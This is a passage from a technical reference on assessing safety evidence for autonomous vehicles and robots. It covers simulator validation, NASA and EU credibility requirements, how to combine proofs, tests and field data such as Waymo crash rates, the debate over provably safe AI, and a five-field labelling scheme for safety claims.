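| Passed in simulation | 90 | 4 |
| Failed in simulation | 2 | 4 |

The simulator and the real tests agree in 94% of cases, but the simulator missed four of the eight real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four counts and separating routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. They also warn that evidence may need to be renewed when the driving software, the vehicle or the simulator changes. If the van gets new tyres, for example, the team would have to repeat its braking comparison but probably not its tests of the distance sensor.

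### Matching simulated failures to recorded data

Staging every simulated failure on a track takes a lot of time and labour. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, search existing recordings for the same situation instead. Their method is for perception failures, such as a detector that misses a car in a simulated image. The detector might fail because the situation is difficult, or only because the simulated image looks wrong. The method distinguishes the two as follows:

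1. Engineers describe the situation in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios with random elements. One example describes a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the test vehicle and not in a junction.
2. An algorithm searches a collection of real recordings with labels that give the position, orientation and type of each object. A map supplies the roads and junctions.
3. A recording matches if the Scenic program could have produced its label. To decide this, the algorithm translates both into mathematical constraints and asks a solver whether they can all be true together. It checks one feature at a time, since a single formula for the whole scene soon becomes too large to solve.
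4. Engineers run the detector on the real sensor data from the matching recordings and see whether it fails there too.

Extra objects don't prevent a match, so a scene with three cars can match a description of two. The algorithm also ignores any feature, such as a car's colour, that appears in only the program or only the label. Kim and colleagues tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and report that it was accurate and efficient. Accurate here means that it found the right recordings, not that it predicted how a vehicle would behave.

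The result depends on how precisely the engineers describe the failure. Suppose the detector misses cars only at about 9 m in heavy rain. A search that allows any weather and any distance from 4 to 10 m will return many easier scenes, and the detector's success on those does not show that the failure was a false alarm. The labels may also leave out the cause, such as low sun or a dirty lens. If the search finds nothing, the situation may still occur on the road.

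The method covers single moments, so it cannot show whether the van brakes in time. Checking only simulated failures also leaves out real failures that did not occur in simulation. Engineers could look for those in situations where the detector succeeded in simulation. If the detector succeeded in 40 out of 40 independent recordings matching such a situation, its real failure rate there could still be as high as 7%.

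### What official schemes require

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version dates from March 2024 and has 43 requirements. Teams must record a model's purpose and the criteria it must meet. They must also verify and validate the model and record the range of conditions that the validation covered. When they report results to decision makers, they must describe the uncertainty in numbers or words, or state clearly that no estimate is available. Anyone who uses the model outside its validated range must attach a warning and state in it which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what consequences.

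The standard also grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4. The table summarises the validation grades and gives an example of each for the van.

| Level | Evidence that NASA's standard requires | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Nobody has assessed the simulator |
| 1 | The concept suits a clearly stated problem | A review finds the equations suitable for emergency stops |
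| 2 | Some important results agree with tests of a representative system | Tests of a similar van |
| 3 | All important results agree with tests of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range | The van itself on a track that resembles its streets |
| 4 | All results agree with measurements of the real system in its operating environment, over its whole range | The van itself on its delivery routes, in all permitted conditions |

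At levels 2 to 4, a team may also compare the model with a more detailed simulation that has reached that level. NASA requires the team to determine and report the model's level but leaves decision makers to judge whether it is high enough. The standard's minimum condition for agreement is weak, since the uncertainty ranges of the simulated and measured results need only overlap. A simulated clearance of 2 m, give or take 3 m, overlaps with a measured clearance of 0.1 m, but it would be useless for deciding whether the van is safe. The team's own limit on acceptable error therefore matters more than this minimum condition. A companion handbook from NASA (2025) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

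In the European Union, the credibility of simulation is part of vehicle approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Part 4 covers the "virtual toolchain", the models and programs that a manufacturer uses for simulated tests. It sets out the components of a credibility assessment and the documentation they require, so a manufacturer has to justify the simulator as well as present its results. Because Part 4 is written as principles, the approval authority has to judge whether the evidence is good enough in each case. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has produced technical guidance for this assessment. An amendment (European Commission, 2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and adapted several definitions to the developing United Nations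 rules.

Those rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, UNECE's testing guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), short for "automated driving system", is a draft from July of that year. It proposes provisions on the credibility of manufacturers' virtual tests for a planned UN regulation and a related global technical regulation. The van team can use the draft to plan its tests but can't cite it as a legal requirement, and any adopted regulation may be worded differently.

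Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also accepts some virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that its protocol requires physical checks of the simulation but allows it to assume perfect perception within a set procedure. A good result would therefore support a claim about how the van brakes after detecting the vehicle ahead, but not a claim that the van will detect that vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues also say such schemes leave three questions open: which physical comparisons are sufficient, how far the evidence extends beyond the tested conditions, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect approval. For the van, an assessor would have to decide whether 95% confidence is enough and whether errors measured on a track also apply to the van's delivery streets.

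## Weighing proofs, simulations and field experience together

By this stage the van team has a theorem with assumptions, a simulator with a measured error and some braking tests. Nobody can average a theorem, a percentage and a stopping distance into one score. The team can join them by splitting the probability of harm according to whether the proof's assumptions hold:

P(harm) = P(harm and assumptions hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(harm | assumptions fail)

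The chance of harm once the assumptions have failed is at most 1, so the total probability of harm is at most the probability of harm while the assumptions hold plus the probability that they fail.

### What a proof is worth when its assumptions can fail

A correct proof makes the first term zero. In claim (a), harm means running into the vehicle ahead, so other kinds of harm must be assessed separately. If the assumptions fail once in 10,000 hours of driving, the evidence supports an upper limit of one collision in 10,000 hours, however careful the proof is. A van that works 8 hours a day on 300 days a year drives 2,400 hours, so for a fleet of 100 vans the limit is 24 such collisions a year. The true number may be much lower, because a van with weak brakes hits the vehicle ahead only if that vehicle also stops hard at the wrong moment.

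The team also has to show that violations occur in at most one in 10,000 hours. By the rule for failure-free trials, this takes about 30,000 hours without a violation for 95% confidence, or about six and a half weeks of work for 100 vans. If there is one violation, it takes about 47,000 hours. An hour counts only if the team would have noticed a violation in it. For instance, a log without hard braking is little evidence for the braking assumption.

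Claim (a) depends on several assumptions, and the guarantee no longer holds if any one of them is violated. If separate tests support a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours for each of four assumptions, the team has to add the limits, which gives one failure in 2,500 hours. The sum is a valid upper limit even if the failures are related.

To support a lower limit, the team has to show that a failed assumption seldom leads to a collision. It can test this in simulation by breaking an assumption on purpose. Suppose each violation lasts an hour, and the team cuts the simulated van's braking to 3 m/s² and runs 299 independent hours of ordinary traffic without a collision. The chance of a collision during a violation is then below 1% with 95% confidence. Combined with the limit on how often violations occur, this gives a limit of one collision in a million hours. Since either figure could be wrong,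 the confidence in the combined limit is only 90%. The simulator must also be valid for slippery roads, and its traffic must resemble the traffic on days when the brakes fall short. The 1,000 episodes behind claim (b) don't count toward the 1% figure if the van had good brakes in all of them.

### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation above multiplies two numbers correctly, because the team measured the second one under the condition that the first describes. Multiplying two overall failure rates is a common mistake. Suppose the van's distance sensor fails on 0.1% of trips, and its brakes fall short on 0.1% of trips. Multiplying gives one trip in a million on which both fail. But heavy rain affects both:

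| Weather | Share of trips | Sensor fails | Brakes fall short | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Anything else | 99% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.000025% |
| All trips | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0025% |

The sensor and the brakes both fail on about 25 trips in a million, which is 25 times the figure given by multiplying their separate failure rates. Almost all of those trips are in the rain. Rain, as a shared cause, accounts for the whole difference, because the sensor has no effect on the brakes and the two failures are independent within each kind of weather.

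The rate at which the sensor and brakes both fail is the sensor's failure rate times the brakes' failure rate on trips when the sensor has failed. Without data on those trips, a team can claim only that this combined rate is no higher than the smaller of the two overall rates, which here is 0.1%.

Weather and power supplies are the obvious shared causes of failure, but components can also share a software library, a supplier, a maintenance crew or a mistaken requirement. Evidence can also share a source of error. If the team took the figure of 6 m/s² from a brake manufacturer's brochure and used it in both the proof and the simulator, their results will agree even if the brochure is wrong.

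### What field experience adds and costs

Field experience on public roads shows directly how often situations arise and how real sensors respond to them, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, recount two crashes that helped to shut down driverless programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

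The rarest outcomes also take the longest to measure. The figure of 275 million miles, cited at the start for a fleet that wants to match human drivers, comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would drive n miles without a death with probability e^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n). Setting this to 5% gives

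n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. If the fleet is only as safe as human drivers, it will cause three deaths on average over the first 275 million miles.

Even a perfect record over that distance shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than the average driver. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to occur at the human rate.

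#### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can measure them sooner. The best data come from Waymo, a robotaxi company. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which Teoh and colleagues list among the company's own reports. It compares 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of January 2025, with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

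Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate was 96% lower for crashes with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Injury crash rates were also significantly lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase, although the mileage may be too low to detect a real increase in a rare type.

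The mileage is too short to settle whether driverless cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. At the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes reported for driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles. A fleet as deadly as average drivers would have had a 58% chance of the same record. Waymo's driverless cars also stayed off motorways and similar roads in those years, so the data don't cover such roads.

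A study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, offers a check from outside Waymo, though no journal has published it yet. The main difficulty in comparing crash rates is that companies had to report trivial contacts, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in driverless operation, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

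At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 200 crashes. The difference would disappear entirely only if the researchers had mistakenly dismissed well over a hundred reportable crashes, but smaller errors of judgement could change its size. The difference also varied between cities. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An operator can't assume the average will apply in the next city.

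Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Claim (a) says the van provably never has this kind of crash. The van's supported limit can be compared with the human rate for police-reported crashes of every kind, which is 200 in 50 million miles. That is one per 250,000 miles, or one per 10,000 hours at 25 mph. A proof whose assumptions fail once in 10,000 hours therefore limits rear-end collisions, by itself, only to the rate at which human drivers have crashes of every kind.

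Injury counts can make driverless crashes look less severe, because the cars are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all operators and found nobody aboard in about 52% of driverless crashes. Among those severe enough to compare, 28% injured someone, against 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the share to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Tow counts can make driverless crashes look more severe. The automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to operators recovering any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage.

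Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property-damage claims were 88% lower, and injury claims 92% lower, than for drivers generally. These measures have different weaknesses, and together they are strong evidence that this fleet crashes less than people do on the streets it has used.

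Waymo's own figures are more recent. EVwire, a trade newsletter, relayed a March 2026 company update covering more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo has also published a rate of 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That is one crash per 100 million miles, so the rate must be based on very few events.

#### Software changes and older mileage

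According to EVwire, Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the software will probably change in that time. Suppose an operator of this size releases a major update every six weeks. Each version then drives 24 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, they support an upper limit of only 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 11 times the human rate.

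After a software update, the value of earlier mileage as evidence depends on what was measured. Records of how hard other drivers brake remain useful as long as the new software does not change how those drivers react to the vehicle. Brake tests also remain useful if the brakes are the same. But crash-free miles and simulated episodes from the old version count towards the new one only if the operator can show that the update made nothing worse, for example by running both versions through the same scenarios. Some analysts might give old miles half weight, but they would be choosing that figure by judgement.

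A fleet's long-run crash rate includes the effects of every software update so far and of how the operator tests updates, so it is stronger evidence about the operator as an organisation than about the newest software version.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In most safety cases, human reviewers decide whether the separate pieces of evidence together support that conclusion. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines the evidence automatically. It builds on Scenic, the scenario language used to match simulated failures with recordings.

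Engineers first divide the system into components and write a contract for each. A contract has the form "if these assumptions hold, this component guarantees that". For instance, if the controller commands full braking, the brakes reduce the speed by at least a set amount. The engineers then support each contract in one of three ways:

- **Tests.** The tool runs random simulations and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen level of confidence.
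- **Proofs.** Lean 4, a theorem prover, checks a proof of the contract. An accepted proof counts as a probability of 1.
- **Assumptions.** The engineers enter a probability and a confidence level themselves, based on something like a manufacturer's specification.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool calculates that both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This amounts to adding their failure probabilities, so the result is not too optimistic even if the contracts fail from a shared cause.

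Another rule lets a proof reduce the amount of testing. Engineers split all situations into a share s where the proof applies and a remainder where tests support a probability p. The overall probability is then at least s + (1 − s) × p.

#### The two case studies

The first case study is close to the van's situation. A simulated car must stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead, and it measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The study assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar to be accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser to be equally accurate in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. The car uses the middle of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the middle reading must be too, because it is either one of theirs or lies between them. Vin and colleagues' proof of this covered 35% of the situations,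 and they spent all of the simulation time on the other 65%.

The second case study is a simulated drone flying along a wall in the wind. Here the proofs and the assumed sensor and flight limits covered 53% of the situations. The table compares the results with those from testing each system as a whole for the same eight hours.

| Case study | Supported probability, whole system tested | Supported probability, combined evidence | Confidence |
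|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The braking result combines the probabilities for the distance reading and the brakes. In the whole-system tests, the distance reading met its contract with a probability of at least 92.55%. The engineers assumed that the brakes meet theirs with a probability of at least 99%, so the probability that both meet their contracts is at least 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55%.

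The car is equally safe in both columns, but combining the evidence let the engineers support a stronger claim about its safety with the same computing time. Within 15 minutes, the combined method exceeded the result that the whole-system tests reached after eight hours. Even with a supported probability of 94.59%, the car could still break its distance rule in about one simulated drive out of 18.

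The gain also depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the tool treats as certain. If each of the two sensors failed to meet its guarantee in 1% of the cases the guarantee covers, up to 2% of the untested 35% could go wrong, and the result could fall by as much as 0.7 percentage points, to about 93.9%. The gain would disappear only if the guarantees failed in almost 9% of the untested cases.

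ScenicProver also assumes that pieces of evidence are independent when it multiplies their confidence levels, as in 99.9% × 99.9% ≈ 99.8%. The assumption matters little here, because adding the two 0.1% chances of error gives 0.2%, and so the same 99.8% confidence, without it. Neither calculation accounts for an error that all the simulated tests share, such as an unrealistic model of rain. Vin and colleagues say their test results are sound only for the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

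Dividing the system into components also reduces the retesting needed after software changes. Vin and colleagues point out that any change invalidates all earlier tests of the whole system, whereas a change to one component requires new evidence only for that component. The reduction is smallest for perception software, which changes often and takes the most testing. Perception was the only part of the braking study that needed simulation, so a new camera network would mean repeating all eight hours of simulation.

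### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how far this kind of argument can go, and about whether proof should come first when the system is a powerful AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro took the strongest position for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability at any task). They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Their examples include hardware that runs only programs with a checked safety proof, and machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA.

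*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification in the model. The result may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a guarantee that harm never happens.

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, has worked on proofs at a smaller scale. He and his colleagues developed perception contracts, which state how far a perceived position may be from the true one before a controller's safety proof no longer holds. Engineers can measure how often the real perception software stays within that limit. This fits the accounting for the van well, because it replaces a vague assumption with one whose failure rate can be measured. Vin and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner, but note that it applies only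 to particular kinds of contract.

#### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that strong proofs about AI in the physical world will not be achievable in the near future. Proofs apply to symbols, and he could find no engineered system whose physical behaviour is guaranteed by such a proof. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the proofs did not address the remaining 80%.

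Dickson considered the modelling problem even worse for the threats that worry people most. He argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A buyer also could not easily confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson expected AI to help with finding proofs, but much less with building models and collecting the data they need.

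Omohundro replied that Dickson had set the wrong task. A synthesis machine could refuse every DNA sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved authority. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine enforces this rule, not which sequences are harmful. In general, he wanted designers to build systems that are feasible to verify, rather than try to verify whatever already exists. He pointed to bridges, which last for generations because engineers follow tested rules and know where those rules apply. A theorem prover could check that a design follows such rules.

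One objection to the bridge example was that bridge rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary. He thought this made proof more necessary, because testing covers only some of an attacker's options, while a proof can cover all the attacks in a stated class.

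Other participants cited existing practice. Chip designers have used formal verification for decades, but mainly on small parts of a chip, and they rely on simulation for the whole. One proof about a division circuit took 7.5 hours of computing, although a defender of formal verification replied that a proof has to be found only once. Another example was ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose formal verification covers part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults.

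When pressed on whether anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power and hit a bridge, Omohundro conceded that proof can't prevent physical failures in general, though it can help limit their probability and the damage they do. He also accepted that, for some time, engineers will combine proved components in unproved ways. Dickson welcomed work on weaker guarantees but doubted that they would help much against the most serious threats, where even a 1% chance of failure is too high.

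#### The questions that divide them

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as how often a simple rule can serve as a proxy for a complicated harm. The signature rule works if the authority signs only safe sequences and if people cannot get DNA from older machines that lack the lock. Biologists can investigate both conditions without simulating a body. It is hard to think of a comparable rule for misinformation, which Dickson also discusses, because the harm depends on what readers do with a text.

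It is also unclear whether AI will speed up modelling and measurement as much as it speeds up proof. The evidence since 2024 supports Omohundro on proofs. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the braking car by hand, while an AI coding tool wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. Lean checked them, so nobody had to trust the AI. But the sensor and flight limits in the drone study were assumptions, and someone would still have to test a real drone in a wind tunnel to establish them, however fast the prover.

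A third disagreement concerns whether an outsider can confirm that a machine matches its proof. Dickson expected this to require continuous physical inspection. Omohundro proposed hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it needs to work. Comparable chips already protect phones, but one participant observed that they are not provably secure, though they are probably good enough against attackers who are not very determined.

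A proof's assumptions are hardest to assess when somebody may attack them. The accounting for the van treats violations as accidents that occur at a steady rate, so 30,000 hours without one are good evidence about the next 10,000, but an attacker looks for a violation and causes it on purpose. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents. A computer could run for years without such an error and still fail on the first day that someone tried to cause one. Field experience without attackers therefore puts no limit on how often the assumptions will fail under attack. Deliberate attacks like those on Boeing's helicopter give better evidence, but only about what the attackers tried.

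## Labelling each safety claim with its evidence

Someone who reads only the summary of the van team's design paper cannot tell which of its three claims is a theorem, which is a simulation count and which is an estimate. Evidence labels would solve this. Several labelling schemes exist, but each leaves out something that a reader of the van paper would need.

### What existing schemes record

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* sets a boundary on what each of its three categories of evidence can support.

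| Category | What it supports | Where the support ends |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A property proved within an explicit model | At the stated assumptions, and wherever the model simplifies the real world |
| Statistical | A limit on the probability of failure, or a calibrated estimate of risk | At the stated assumptions and the kind of data behind the estimate |
| Empirical | Safe behaviour observed in particular tests | At the situations tested, with no guarantee for rare ones |

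The survey also records whether the evidence concerns a plan, a complete run of the robot, or its physical contact with an object. A proof that a robot's plan puts the steps in the right order does not show how hard the gripper will squeeze. The survey counts robustness as safety evidence only if researchers connect it to a hazard. A detector that still finds cars in blurred images is robust, but a safety claim also needs evidence that this robustness prevents collisions.

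The "empirical" category is too broad because it covers both simulations and physical trials. The model car's software simulations and its real runs would get the same label, even though none of the modular system's failures at the bend appeared in the simulations. Sorting papers by their strongest supported claim, as the survey does, would also label the van paper "formal" because of claim (a) and hide the weaker support for its other two claims.

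*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades deployment claims about robots on six levels, from T0 to T5. At T0, nobody has substantiated any claim. T1 covers narrow, predefined behaviour within independent physical limits and under constant human supervision. T3 covers a complete task under validated conditions, and T5 covers a claim that the operator keeps justified as the system and its surroundings change. The level depends on capability, remaining risk, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how the operator manages the system in use. Among the factors that matter for safety, the one with the least support limits how high the level can be.

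A level applies only to a particular system, task and setting, and it can fall when evidence goes out of date. A general-purpose robot may therefore have a lower level than a simple factory machine that engineers have tested thoroughly. The framework leaves numerical thresholds to each industry and is not a certification scheme.

The van would be at T0, which is a fair warning to anyone thinking of deploying it. But a team with only a sketch would also be at T0, so the level doesn't show that the van team has a proof and a simulation result, or what either one covers.

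Technology readiness levels are older and more widely used. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes a scale from 1, for basic research, to 9, for technology that has worked in its intended environment as part of a product. In NASA's version, reprinted in the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 2 is a formulated concept, level 4 is a component tested in a laboratory, and level 7 is a prototype demonstrated in its operational environment. The van's safety computer would be at about level 2.

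These levels record how much of a technology exists and where it has worked, but not which safety property was checked or how often the technology fails. The level number alone also may not show which parts of a test were simulated. ISED Canada's *Technology Readiness Levels* describes level 5 as validation in a "relevant environment", which may be simulated. A 1995 NASA paper, reprinted by the National Academies, gives a level 4 example in which control algorithms run partly on a computer and partly on a laboratory bench, with real gyroscopes and simulated vehicle inputs.

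Omitting safety is more serious when a system is autonomous. To address this, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), by a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, proposes a two-dimensional scale that rates both readiness and trust.

### Why one ladder misleads

The formal, statistical and empirical categories seem to form a ranking with proof at the top. On the scale of technology readiness levels, a working product is at the top and analysis appears near the bottom, at level 3. Claim (a) would rank high on the first scale and low on the second, and a braking trial of the finished van would rank the opposite way.

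Both orders are valid because proofs and trials support different claims. A proof shows whether a collision can ever happen if its assumptions hold, while a trial shows what one machine did on one surface on one day. Even a thousand braking trials cannot establish that a collision will never happen. Trials are still needed to check that the brake pads deliver 6 m/s², since no theorem can establish that. If the van team lacks braking data, rechecking the proof with a better theorem prover would strengthen the evidence at the top of the first ladder but would not supply the missing data.

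Singh and colleagues grade fifteen aspects of a test separately, including timing, network realism, and actuator behaviour, rather than placing the whole test on a single scale. Grades range from "strong" to "absent". Under their weakest-evidence rule, a claim is capped at the lowest grade among the aspects it needs. The cap is not a probability of safety, and even a full set of "strong" grades would not prove that the system is safe.

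Someone still has to decide which aspects a claim needs. Singh and colleagues require a reason based on the hazards, so that nobody can drop an aspect because its grade is inconvenient. Their example is the Simplex pattern, in which a verified monitor protects the system and the safety claim may no longer depend on the learned controller's perception. The claim still depends on that perception if the monitor and controller share a sensor that can fail or that an attacker can fool. The monitor also needs its own evidence, including evidence that its stop command takes effect in time.

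Fifteen grades are useful to a reviewer but too many to attach to one sentence in a summary.

### A label with five fields

The label below is this reference's own synthesis of these schemes, not a published standard. It has five fields:

1. **The claim.** State one event or measurement in one sentence. "The robot succeeded in 98% of runs" is too vague if some successes involved knocking things over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* counts those separately, as unsafe successes.
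2. **The kind of support.** This is a formal guarantee, a simulation study, a physical test, field experience or a design argument. Any percentage needs the counts behind it.
3. **What it was obtained on.** Name the equations, the simulator or the machine, with the software version.
4. **The assumptions and conditions covered.** Include the conditions that a proof takes for granted and the range of situations that a test sampled.
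5. **What has not been tested.** This list can never be complete, so it should start with whatever the wording of the claim would lead a reader to take for granted.

The table applies the label to the van's claims as they stand in the design paper.

| Field | Claim (a) | Claim (b) | Claim (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | On a single lane, a van that starts with a safe gap never runs into the vehicle ahead | The van had 0 collisions in 1,000 simulated episodes | The monitor's computer will send a brake command within 0.5 s of the sensor reading that reveals an unsafe gap |
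| Kind of support | Formal guarantee | Simulation study | Design argument |
| Obtained on | Equations for two vehicles | The van's control software on office computers | A specification, a circuit diagram and the published speeds of the parts |
| Assumptions and conditions covered | The van brakes at 6 m/s² or more and starts braking within 0.5 s; the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less; the van knows the gap and both speeds | The scenarios and software versions that the team ran, with simulated sensors, streets and traffic | Every part reaches its published speed, and no part has to wait for another |
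| Not tested | The real van's braking, sensing and response time; the proof also leaves out cyclists and crossing traffic | Real sensors, real brakes and the separate safety computer | The computer, which does not exist; the claim also leaves out the wait for a sensor reading and the brake lag |

A reader of the labels can see that, for a real van, the theorem currently depends on the estimate in claim (c).

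In a summary, the label for claim (a) could be shortened to one line: "Formal guarantee for a two-vehicle model; assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² and a response within 0.5 s; not tested on a vehicle."

Because the label does not measure the quality of the evidence, a careless simulation study and a careful one have the same entry in the second field. A reader still has to check how the team chose its scenarios and what it counted as a failure.

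### Safe-ROS, a published design

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) describe an architecture for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular set of tools that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. The architecture resembles the Simplex pattern. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate safety function stops it when an obstacle is too close. They built a prototype on a small four-wheeled robot intended for inspecting nuclear sites.

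#### What the proofs cover

The prototype implements one safety requirement: when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it must stop immediately. The safety function is a short program, called an agent, that stores facts about the world as "beliefs" and has a single plan. When it receives the belief "too close", it sends a stop signal and then adds the belief "stopped". Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to verify this property:

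*Whenever the agent believes that it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped.*

This property is weaker than the requirement. "Immediately" has become "eventually", because the model checker cannot handle explicit time limits. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, but it would still satisfy the property if it stopped a minute later. The property also concerns the agent's beliefs, not the robot's movement. The agent itself adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the signal, so the property would hold even if the signal never reached the wheels.

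The check replaces the laser scanner with a small program that supplies beliefs directly. In the paper's excerpt, this program supplies only the belief "stopped", at random. A statement of the form "whenever A, then B" is true if A never happens, so the check would mean very little if the full program never supplied "too close". Readers can look at the public code to see whether it does.

A second proof concerns the program that passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. After a stop request, the program should replace every command with zero. The robot runs a Python version, but Benjumea and colleagues modelled the logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the model behaves as intended. In the model, a stop request only sets a flag, and the program sends the zero when the next speed command arrives. The proof therefore doesn't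 show that the robot would stop if the navigation software froze after sending its last command.

#### What the tests cover

Benjumea and colleagues ran the complete system in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and on the physical robot in a laboratory. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the simulated nuclear store, the safety function intervened so often that they adjusted the navigation software. The safety function still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

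The paper does not give the number of cases. Five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 50 out of 50 with a rate of up to 6%. The result also excludes obstacles that the scanner did not detect.

| Claim | Kind of support | Obtained on | Assumptions and conditions covered | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped | Formal guarantee | The agent program, with beliefs in place of sensor data | The agent's beliefs match the world; no time limit | Reaction time under load; sensing errors |
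| After a stop request, only zero-speed commands reach the wheels | Formal guarantee | A Dafny model of the Python program | The Python program matches the model; speed commands keep arriving | Delayed messages; frozen navigation software |
| The robot stops for obstacles that it detects within the limit | Simulation study and physical test, number of runs not given | Gazebo, and one robot in a laboratory | A simulated nuclear store; cones and barrels, some of them moved during the run | A real nuclear site; deliberately injected faults |
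| The safety system can be fully independent of the navigation software | Design argument | The architecture | Separate computers and sensors | Any version with separate hardware |

#### What Benjumea and colleagues say is missing

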